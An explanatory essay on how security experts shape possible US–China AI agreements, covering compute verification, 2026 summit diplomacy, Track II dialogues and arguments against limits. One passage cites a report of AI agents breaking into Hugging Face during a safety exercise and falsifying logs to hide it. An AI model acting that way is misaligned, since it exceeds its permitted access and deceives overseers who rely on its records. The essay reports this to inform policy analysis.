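# Security Experts and the Design of International AI Agreements: Dual Use, Verification and Secrecy

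## Dual use, verification and the state of AI diplomacy

An international AI agreement is an arrangement between states about how they develop or use artificial intelligence. It can range from an emergency telephone line to a treaty that caps what each party builds. People with careers in national security, intelligence and arms control help to design these agreements because governments have already had to decide what to limit, how to check it, how much to keep secret and when evidence establishes a breach for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. No agreement with verified limits on AI is publicly known, so much of the relevant experience comes from those older weapons. That experience applies unevenly to AI, mostly because so many ordinary businesses use AI.

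### One cluster, several uses

A technology is *dual-use* when it has both civilian and military applications, so the same item can be harmless or dangerous depending on its use. One example is a cluster, a large set of specialised chips linked to work on a single problem. The company that owns it might run a shopping assistant on some of the chips. A university laboratory might rent others to search for drug molecules, and an intelligence agency might rent the rest through a contractor to sort satellite photographs. An observer on the road would see one building, one set of cooling units and one power line. The uses differ only in software and data, which the tenants can change without altering the building.

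Military uses of AI include intelligence analysis, advice to commanders, targeting recommendations and the autonomous movement of weapons, as well as back-office work common to large firms (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Still, access to a capable model does not by itself make an army stronger. Researchers at Perry World House (2026), a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, put more weight on how far a military can build a new capability into its training, doctrine and routines. An observer who knew everything about a country's chips and models would still lack much of what a rival defence ministry wants to know. The same researchers think the technology's commercial origins help negotiators in one way, because companies' standards and testing practices are partly public and diplomats can refer to them in an agreement more easily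 than to a classified programme.

*Compute* is the computing capacity that developers use to train or run AI systems. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a *training run*, the computation that produces a model, is measured by its total FLOP. During that run, the developer feeds in data and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. *Inference* is running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. The total for a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and by the number of seconds. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for thirty days (about 2.6 million seconds) perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. Twenty thousand such chips would take fifteen days to reach that total, and 2,500 would take four months. A count of chips therefore puts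 a ceiling on what their owner could have trained in a given period, but it isn't enough to establish what the owner did, since the same chips might have spent the whole period on inference.

A chip's location also does not establish who is using it, because a company can rent computing power in a third country without importing any hardware. In November 2026 the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

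### Monitoring and verification

*Monitoring* means collecting information about what a party to an agreement does. *Verification* means using that information, together with other evidence, to judge whether the party keeps its commitments. People often use the words interchangeably, but the difference matters a lot for AI.

Verification means judging whether a state has kept a promise, so it requires a prior commitment, while monitoring can take place without one. Suppose two states promise to notify each other before any training run above a certain number of FLOP. Each can monitor the other's data centres using satellite photographs and electricity records. Even if this evidence is accurate, it may not show whether a state has kept its promise, because a data centre at full power could be training a very large model or serving millions of customers. To verify compliance, someone has to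 compare the evidence with the promise, weigh the innocent explanations, and judge how much doubt a government can accept.

Monitoring can be unilateral or cooperative. A state can monitor unilaterally, without permission, by taking photographs from orbit, intercepting communications, and reading customs records and published papers. Arms controllers call a state's own remote collection *national technical means*. Cooperative monitoring requires the other side's consent and covers declarations, visits by inspectors, and instruments that the host allows into its buildings. The United States and Russia relied on both under New START, the treaty limiting their strategic nuclear forces. Perry World House notes that the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

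Satellites can monitor a dual-use cluster without anyone's cooperation, but they show only the outside of the building, which reveals very little about how the cluster is used. Inspectors can get closer to the software and data, but only as close as the host permits, and the host has its own reasons to refuse access.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed, 2024 to September 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have made a few joint statements about AI. In November 2024, some months after official talks on AI in Geneva, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement doesn't define "human control", and neither government offered the other a way to verify it. Perry World House observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm launching a nuclear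 weapon on its own, but have made no formal commitments to renounce such uses. The 2024 statement also covers only the final decision, whereas Lonergan worries about two nuclear-armed powers building AI into the systems and procedures that lead up to it.

Economic officials led the next step, almost two years later. Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at a bank's offices in New York. Lonergan recounts that US officials used the meeting to propose a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the AI exchanges took place during consultations on economic and trade issues.

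After the summit, the two governments announced roughly the same two things, a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, but described them differently. The White House called the first the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". It also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, kept the ordinary term in *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin of 26 September that reported a dialogue on artificial intelligence, with the next round in November, and a channel for "AI-related incidents". The Chinese government's readout also said that the countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI must stay under human control. Neither point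 appears in the American lines on the dialogue and channel that Lonergan quotes.

The disagreement over the name may be only about wording, since the Trump administration uses "SI" for the technology in general. But the name would matter in an agreement that imposed obligations. If one party took "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced models and the other took "AI" to include ordinary targeting software, they would disagree about which incidents they had to report.

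Most of the practical details were missing. The White House did not make clear when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, as the Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). By mid-November, the public still did not know who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) suspected that the hotline might amount to Bessent and his counterpart agreeing to pick up their phones, and cited a report that China had been noncommittal about anything more formal. Xinhua's bulletin is some evidence against that report, because it lists the channel among the points the two sides had agreed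 on.

Observers disagree about whether the summit could have achieved more. Prescott called it a missed chance and thought that some understanding, even one in which each country acted in parallel, could have reduced the danger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Trump's remarks fit McGuire's view better. The day before the visit began, he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. After meeting Xi, he said that he wanted to leave AI where it was and that China felt the same.

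### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

On 10 November, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, Bessent said that their meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

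After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump told NBC that they had both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of the minimum (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI and would allow nothing to "control or stifle" it (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The two remarks are compatible if the guardrails are few and voluntary, but it is hard to see how both could be consistent with a binding limit.

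Bessent made the most specific claim a day later. In a television interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said both that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes and that the two sides accept that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a ship's automatic defences firing at an incoming missile, while the second would exclude them and much else, and leaves open what counts as major. Either would go well beyond the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons.

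The Chinese account is more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is one leader's appeal, and it does not mention military operations. The Chinese readout did record a joint pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but the United States had not yet published its own readout when that report appeared on 20 November. For now, the evidence for the agreement on military decisions is Bessent's statement. The two leaders also met Russia's president that day and agreed to three-way talks on reducing nuclear risks, but the account in City News Service's *China, Russia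 and US Issue Peace Declaration* does not mention AI.

It is less clear whether the dialogue met as promised. Reports from the days after the summit describe the leaders' conversation but mention no separate session of officials with its own agenda or joint text. Such a session could have taken place quietly or later in the month. Alternatively, the leaders' conversation may have been the exchange due by November, since Bessent had said that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

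None of these steps limits what either country may build, train or deploy, or gives either a way to verify what the other is doing. Lonergan likewise argues that the September arrangements are not arms control, because they do not restrain innovation, change the balance of AI power or include enforcement or verification. She treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. The firm restrictions of that November came only from the United States, whose Commerce Department issued its new rules on remote access to chips three days before the leaders met. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

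### Wanting proof and guarding secrets

Even a modest incident channel shares a problem with stricter agreements, which is that each government needs a way to check what the other tells it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose the hospital is in China and the attack came from an American laboratory's agent, a model that takes actions through software tools with little supervision. Washington sends an alert saying it was an accident. Beijing would be unwise to rely on the alert alone, because an accident and a deliberate attack may look the same from inside the hospital.

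To tell them apart, Chinese officials would want the logs, the instructions that the laboratory had given the agent, and perhaps access to the model. Each of these would also show them how capable the model was and which weaknesses in Chinese software it had exploited. American officials would rather send only the sentence. If the countries' roles were reversed, their preferences would be too. Even the logs might not settle the matter. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

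Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought that such a channel could stay useful during periods of tension, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

A limit on training would require far more disclosure. To show that the cluster described earlier had not carried out a forbidden training run, its owner might have to account for everything it did carry out, including the company's product, the laboratory's unpublished research and the agency's photographs. The rivalry between the United States and China makes every such disclosure riskier, and each government wants proof of what the other is doing while revealing as little as it can about itself. In McGuire's view,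 the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. A leader in that position guards its methods, and a pursuer may not want to show how far behind it is.

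## What security experts do in the design of an agreement

A government that wants proof of a rival's conduct while keeping its own secret needs experts from several professions, because the person who can draft a promise usually can't judge whether a satellite would detect a breach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example of an agreement that would need all of them. The United States and China would each agree not to carry out any training run above a set amount of computation without declaring it in advance and letting the other monitor it. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, assumes for the sake of argument that both governments value early warning enough to accept some monitoring.

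### Five jobs behind one promise

Negotiators put the promise into words that a government can enforce. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, stops, and two months later resumes from the saved copy with another 6 × 10²⁵. The finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the developer broke the rule if the limit applies to all the computation behind a model, but had nothing to declare if it applies to each stretch separately. Negotiators have to anticipate such cases. They also have to settle who declares a run that two companies share across a border, how many days ahead, and what the other party may do when no declaration arrives.

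Security experts do much of their work before negotiations begin. Ryan Hass, who handled China on the National Security Council staff under President Obama, called the Biden administration's one official AI dialogue with China "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said the two delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what the meeting could achieve.

In China, the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control handles AI as well as nuclear weapons and missiles. The United States divides the subject among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. With the Treasury secretary leading the 2026 talks, American officials who have drafted arms control texts would have to come from other agencies.

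Intelligence analysts advise on what their own side could detect, and how soon. In the earlier example, a training run took thirty days on 10,000 chips and fifteen days on 20,000. If an agency typically takes three weeks to notice a hidden cluster and work out its purpose, it could catch the smaller cluster before the run ended but would identify the larger one about a week after its run had finished. A negotiator who hears this might ask for faster reporting or drop the clause. Daley thinks a system that finds a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Analysts can also estimate how often an innocent data centre looks suspicious from outside.

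Weapons scientists and inspectors design verification methods and try to defeat them. For AI, most of these experts would be chip engineers, cryptographers and people who have run large computing clusters, and they would check, for example, whether an operator could forge a usage log. Robin Geiss, who heads the United Nations' disarmament research institute, would give scientists a larger role. He suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define, according to the South China Morning Post. Scientists can say what a system above a threshold can do, but how much of that a government should tolerate is a political judgement. Daley recalls that in 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to check a nuclear test ban and Washington asked for seven, numbers that did not come from seismologists.

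Counterintelligence officers protect a state against foreign spies, and they check what each proposed measure would reveal beyond its intended purpose. Suppose the parties exchange only regular totals of chip use. Daley points out that a series of such reports could expose the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that breakdowns in the series could show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could combine the totals with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers to estimate when the next model will be ready. It could also store the data and analyze them again with better tools in ten years. An officer concerned about these risks will advise narrowing or refusing the reports, which leaves the other side's analysts with less information.

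Former officials, the fifth group, test ideas that governments aren't ready to voice. They often do this in a *Track II dialogue*, a series of unofficial talks between experts from rival states. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, told Brookings that such talks leave governments with "total deniability". He added that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies.

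Other former officials contribute through essays and research institutes. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a former assistant secretary of defense, argued in 2023 that the United States and China should begin work on arms control for AI. They wanted the two presidents to discuss the dangers in person and scientists from both countries to form a group to advise on next steps. Steve Kelly served in the FBI and on the National Security Council staff before he joined the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation in California. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, urge the two governments to start talking regularly before an emergency forces them to. Jason Matheny directed the research agency of the US intelligence services and later became president of RAND, a policy institute that does much of its work for the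 Pentagon.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Nuclear test bans are the clearest case of technical work that came before a political agreement. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell the two apart. The 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, made up of government-appointed specialists, to work out how countries could pool their seismic data.

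The Group ran three large trials. In 1984 seismic stations around the world exchanged short readings, such as a wave's arrival time and strength. In 1991 they exchanged the recordings themselves, which hold much more information about what caused a tremor. From 1995 the Group ran a continuous trial of a worldwide network, with a shared data centre near Washington. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature the following year. Daley notes that its verification system adopted concepts the Group had spent two decades developing and testing.

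The exercises let engineers find and fix faults before a missed explosion could lead to an accusation under a treaty. By the time diplomats were drafting the text, their governments had years of shared results on what the network could do. Those results were not enough to make every government willing to be bound, and the United States and China signed the treaty but did not ratify it.

Daley thinks an AI counterpart is worth having but could not take decades. He wants short cycles of testing, with room for revision between them. These might start as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. He would involve government agencies, AI laboratories, hardware security specialists, chip makers, the large cloud companies and independent scientists. The participants would measure what a candidate system can detect, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

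In one round, a host might run fifty jobs on its own cluster and secretly make ten of them forbidden training runs, some split into pieces and some disguised as inference. A visiting team receives only the signed usage records that a treaty would provide and has a week to identify the ten. Suppose it finds eight and wrongly flags four innocent jobs, so a third of its alarms are false. A separate team then tries to learn from the same records what the innocent jobs were for. Three or four rounds would give both governments numbers to argue about, which they lack today.

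Seismology was probably an easier subject than AI, though. A recording of an earthquake reveals little about the country that made it, while a record from an AI cluster may contain the very information the owner wants to hide. Rock also transmits waves the same way from decade to decade, but better training methods keep changing what a developer can achieve with a given number of FLOP, so a result from one round could be out of date by the next. The Group also worked within existing diplomatic machinery, as Daley points out, and AI has nothing similar.

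### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The closest thing to preparatory work on AI between the United States and China has been a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, which has involved discussion but no instruments or trials. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held the dialogue since October 2019. It had gone through eleven rounds by January 2025, according to Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), and fourteen by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The participants met in third countries, and online during the pandemic.

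Some of the participants had held high office. Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy under President Biden and later led the American delegation. Hass and Edelman also took part. On the Chinese side, a former vice foreign minister helped start the dialogue after Brookings approached her at a forum in Beijing in July 2019. Most of the other participants who have spoken publicly are researchers. They include Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting of the Tsinghua centre, Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Xiao put the pool of Chinese experts at twenty to thirty, not all of whom attended every meeting.

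Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, helped to found the dialogue because he feared an arms race in which neither country understood the other's intentions. He told Brookings that the participants published nothing about it for the first few years, which made it easier to speak freely. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail, and Meserole thought these had mattered most. If American officers believe that their Chinese counterparts don't understand the technology's weaknesses, they will expect China to deploy it carelessly and feel pressure to cut corners themselves, and Chinese officers can reason the same way. A memo that describes the failures accurately gives the other side less reason to cut corners, though it can't prove that the writers' own armed forces have read it.

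Schneider's scenarios served a similar purpose. She began with short hypotheticals, including accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons and cases that touched on nuclear use. She wrote them so that nobody could tell whether the failing system was American or Chinese. At later in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams and tried to stop an AI error from escalating a conventional war. The teams took turns proposing scenarios, and she found that the differences between their choices showed which accidents each side feared most.

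Early on, the participants noticed that they were using the same words differently, so they set out to write a glossary. They were encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five official nuclear powers had published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion. The AI glossary came out in August 2024 as two documents. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* gives the American experts' definitions, and the Chinese experts compiled their own. Dong, who worked on the terms, said the aim with a phrase such as "meaningful human control" was to find out why the two sides understood it differently. This helps diplomats see where a text will cause disagreement, but it doesn't give them a definition that both governments could sign.

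### From a map of crises to red lines

The dialogue's members have also published proposals under their own names. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, begins by dividing a crisis into four phases to sort the dangers: a trigger occurs, a military system acts, the action does harm, and the injured state responds. The trigger may be a technical failure, such as an error in the model or a distorted signal, or a government's decision to use a system provocatively. Since the response may rely on AI too, it can also fail and start the sequence again.

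Governments can't address every trigger at once, so Sisson considers three ways to rank them. They could multiply the probability of each event by the harm it would do, but there is no accepted method for estimating the probabilities. They could count the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system causes a crisis, though nobody will foresee every scenario. Or they could start with the systems closest to deployment, which depends on predicting how fast the technology develops. She has no strong preference. In a published reply, Sun favoured starting with systems near deployment while watching for less mature ones that might suddenly advance.

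Kahl's reply contains the longest list of practical steps. The two militaries could notify each other of exercises with AI-enabled systems, exchange documents on how they test such systems without sharing code, and agree on ways to authenticate a voice or message on a crisis line in case someone fakes it with AI. In routine encounters, such as one aircraft intercepting another, a human would have to approve any use of weapons. He doubted that the two countries could verify much more. Military and civilian networks may contain the same software, and an observer can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. Kahl called this a "double-distinguishability problem".

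Xiao Qian's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025) describes a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Xiao writes that China sees American export controls as an attempt to contain its AI industry. She wants each government to say which areas are too sensitive for cooperation and to stop expanding those areas.

In September 2026, about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, a pair of papers by Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control,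 and the victim could mistake the result for a strike the other government had ordered.

Jiang proposed explicit red lines under which AI would never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. In the kind of case he had in mind, as The Straits Times describes it, one country's defensive system reacts automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the reaction for an attack and retaliates before anyone has established what happened. With a hotline, the first country could at least tell the other that the operation was unauthorised or still under investigation.

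These proposals sound alike but would lead to different results if an American officer approved an AI-assisted intrusion into a Chinese nuclear command network. Sisson's rule would allow it, because a human made the decision. Jiang's red line would probably allow it too, since the attack was not autonomous. Kahl's earlier suggestion, that both countries pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command at all, would forbid it. Violations of his pledge would also be somewhat easier to judge from the outside, because investigators who found an AI tool in the network would have evidence of a breach. Under the other two rules, they would still need to learn who in Washington had approved the operation.

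In his reply to Sisson, Sun observed that in many systems the human nominally in charge does little more than give formal assent. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang himself calls for more research on actual military applications to establish what counts as meaningful control. Without that research, two governments could accept the same red line and automate to quite different degrees.

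The hotline has a different weakness. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the value of the existing military crisis line because Chinese officials did not take American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Jiang's scenario allows only minutes. A new line would help only if Beijing also let a fairly junior officer use it, and AI specialists cannot judge whether the Chinese military hierarchy would allow that.

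### Influence claimed and influence shown

Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals. The Straits Times says that the dialogue's work helps inform official discussions, but gives no example of a decision that the work changed. Kelly and colleagues note that American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before the leaders met in September. There is little reason to credit Jiang's paper for those plans, because the papers appeared only a fortnight before the meeting and Kahl had already suggested standard procedures for communicating about accidents with AI-enabled systems. The officials' plan was also vaguer than a military hotline.

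The strongest claim concerns the Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. Kahl said in January 2025 that the dialogue's members had agreed on this aim and were "proud to say" the presidents had endorsed it. He did not say that the dialogue caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, went further at the same event and said that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". His claim is hard to accept as it stands, because the two teams wrote separate glossaries, and publishing them three months before the statement doesn't show that either president's staff used them.

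Others also contributed to the commitment to human control. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, and Michael Depp recall in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that they had argued for such a commitment in a 2024 article, and they add that the United States had made its own earlier. Pranay Vaddi, who was then the National Security Council's senior director for arms control, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he and Chris McGuire were also thinking about AI and nuclear weapons while in government. If the dialogue made a difference, it was more likely in Beijing, where it may have shown officials that the Americans meant the same thing by the sentence. That is plausible, but documenting it would require a Chinese official's testimony or an internal draft that borrowed the dialogue's language.

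Such proof may never appear, because governments like Track II partly because they can deny that it influenced them. The influence of the Group of Scientific Experts is easier to prove, since governments appointed its members and anyone can compare the network it tested with the one the treaty set up. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has a documented record of keeping experts from both countries talking for seven years, through two changes of administration in Washington, and of showing where their vocabularies differ. Xiao said in 2025 that the dialogue had achieved its original aims of communication and understanding among experts, but that political tension had limited its progress.

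### Interests and blind spots

Former officials have experience that outsiders lack. Someone who has prepared a summit knows which office has to approve the wording, and someone who has read intelligence on a foreign weapons programme knows how incomplete it usually is. But an official who left in 2023 has classified knowledge only up to that year, and AI has changed a great deal since. Edelman concedes that a Track II group can never claim better access than the government's own negotiators.

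Outsiders also can't check an argument that rests on classified evidence. If a former intelligence officer says that the United States would certainly detect a hidden cluster, readers have to trust the officer's memory and the underlying evidence. Daley suggests that a panel of people with security clearances, or people whom both sides trust, could assess the sensitive methods and publish only its conclusions, with a range of uncertainty. The public would still have to trust the panel, but its members could correct one another. Daley accepts that the arrangement would fail if either party distrusted the panel or how it handled information.

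The experts' employment and funding are a further reason to treat their views with care. Vaddi now works at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear warheads and also develops equipment for monitoring treaties. He says he speaks for himself, not the laboratory. Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies that would be bound by any limit on training. RAND depends heavily on government contracts. The Chinese participants work for universities and institutes that answer to the state, and openly breaking with official policy could have serious consequences for them.

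None of this shows that any of them has slanted an argument to suit their interests, and those interests differ. A laboratory that builds sensors might gain from an intrusive agreement, while an AI company might prefer a less intrusive one. Daley's rules for technical tests would help, since he asks for disclosed funding, threat models the parties have agreed in advance, and independent replication.

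Habits from nuclear weapons work are harder to notice because they look like expertise. Meserole and his colleagues began with two countries partly because nuclear norms had started between two powers and spread outwards. That may be sensible, but other states host chips and cloud services, and private companies own most of the technology. Edelman makes the point about ownership himself and warns that meetings between governments generally exclude companies. Daley sees a deeper difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Some nuclear agreements rested on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. A government that believes a lead in AI could become permanent has much less reason to accept parity, however well an agreement is drafted.

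Many nuclear specialists have also come to AI late, some of them reluctantly. Vaddi recalls colleagues asking why they should take on AI when they had so many other problems, and he says that he and McGuire have probably spent more time on nuclear weapons than on AI. This lack of experience with AI shows in what the dialogue discussed. By 2025 Hass had noticed that the Chinese participants were more doubtful about artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or surpasses human thinking across most tasks. Dong attributed this to a Chinese tradition that treats knowledge as an endless accumulation of experience, and to Chinese companies' preference for practical applications. She may be right about the attitudes, but negotiators deciding which models an agreement should cover need to know what current systems can do and how quickly that is changing.

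A cryptographer can design a record that is very hard to forge without knowing how a counterintelligence service would read ten years of such records, or why a ministry would refuse to produce them. Lu, who works on cybersecurity, told Brookings that diplomats in his field spent years on norms of responsible behaviour, but states ended up accusing each other of breaking them because nobody had the technology to verify that behaviour. He thought the people working on AI governance had made a better start by concentrating on safety, a more technical subject on which common ground is easier to find, and that those working on cyberspace should learn from them.

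## Deciding whether to seek an agreement, and in what form

American specialists disagree about whether their government should seek an agreement to limit AI, partly because they draw different lessons from the only official AI talks the Biden administration held with China.

### The Geneva talks of 2024

Biden and Xi authorised the talks when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva the following May. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese officials treated its worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. *MAD problem* gives a harsher account, drawn from people familiar with the talks, in which the Chinese side refused to discuss safety at all until Washington lifted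 those controls.

Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, remembers the Chinese officials as professional and courteous, but he says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that they "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". The United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats, which several American accounts treat as a sign that China wasn't serious. But the Foreign Ministry's arms control department conducts China's diplomacy on AI, so China may have sent diplomats only because of how its government divides work. The only two participants who have spoken under their own names, Center and Daniel Remler, are both American, and a Chinese delegate might describe the talks differently.

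Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought that Chinese officials were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence, so losing control of AI seemed abstract to them. Officials who fear a trap need reassurance about what they would lose under a limit, while those who doubt the danger need evidence of it.

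Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, suspects the lack of interest was partly feigned. He says leaders of top Chinese laboratories complain openly about their shortage of computing power, and that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". If he is right, China trails because of this shortage rather than by choice, and it may cite its weakness to get better terms.

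China's position later shifted, though. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, written after the Woodside meeting, reported that China would not yet commit to keeping autonomy out of its nuclear command. A year later, Xi joined Biden in the statement on human control of nuclear weapons, a narrower promise but more than China had been willing to make before.

### Beijing's reasons

Chinese officials and scholars say they take the dangers of AI seriously but are wary of how security arguments might be used. In July 2026 Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and in the same speech opposed "overstretching the national security concept". According to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. This fear has a basis, since the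 US government has already cited national security to justify blacklists and export controls. A Chinese scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* wants talks on cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear red lines, but she doesn't want security to become a pretext for restricting civilian AI, cloud services or scientific exchange.

Events in the weeks before the September summit made the fear worse. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that on 8 September two American security agencies accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models, a practice known as distillation. China's commerce ministry called it normal industry behaviour. Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown. He also wanted to block sales of chip-making equipment to China. Chinese state media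 denounced the slowdown as a ploy to delay the country's development.

In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, argues that Beijing takes the risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Figures from the research group Concordia AI, cited in The Korea Times, only partly support the claim that Beijing takes the risk seriously. Monthly output of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, but only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside any release in the past year.

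The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* attributes China's suspicion of arms control partly to the belief that negotiations weakened the Soviet Union and hastened its decline. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened American and Soviet leaders into taking negotiations seriously.

### The case against limits

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject limits on AI altogether. Michaela Dodge studies security policy at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. A missile treaty works by counting missiles and capping their number. AI, they argue, is an industrial capability that depends on chips, factories, electricity and skilled people, and treating it as a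 class of weapons is a "category error". The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector's inventory would look the same in either case.

They also argue that an agreement would bind only one side. American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would block enforcement in China. China also lags in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up. As precedents, they cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of later agreements. They add that treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons covered, while a cheating opponent continued to learn.

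Instead of an agreement, they want the United States and its allies to deny China as much as possible, including hardware, rented computing power, software and talent, and to develop AI as fast as they can. They cite estimates that the West's hold on the key inputs could last five to ten years.

According to a note at the end of the paper, Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section containing the count-and-cap argument. Its ideas came from one author's conversation with Claude, and both authors edited the text. The argument may still be right, but it carries less weight as testimony from people who have worked on treaties.

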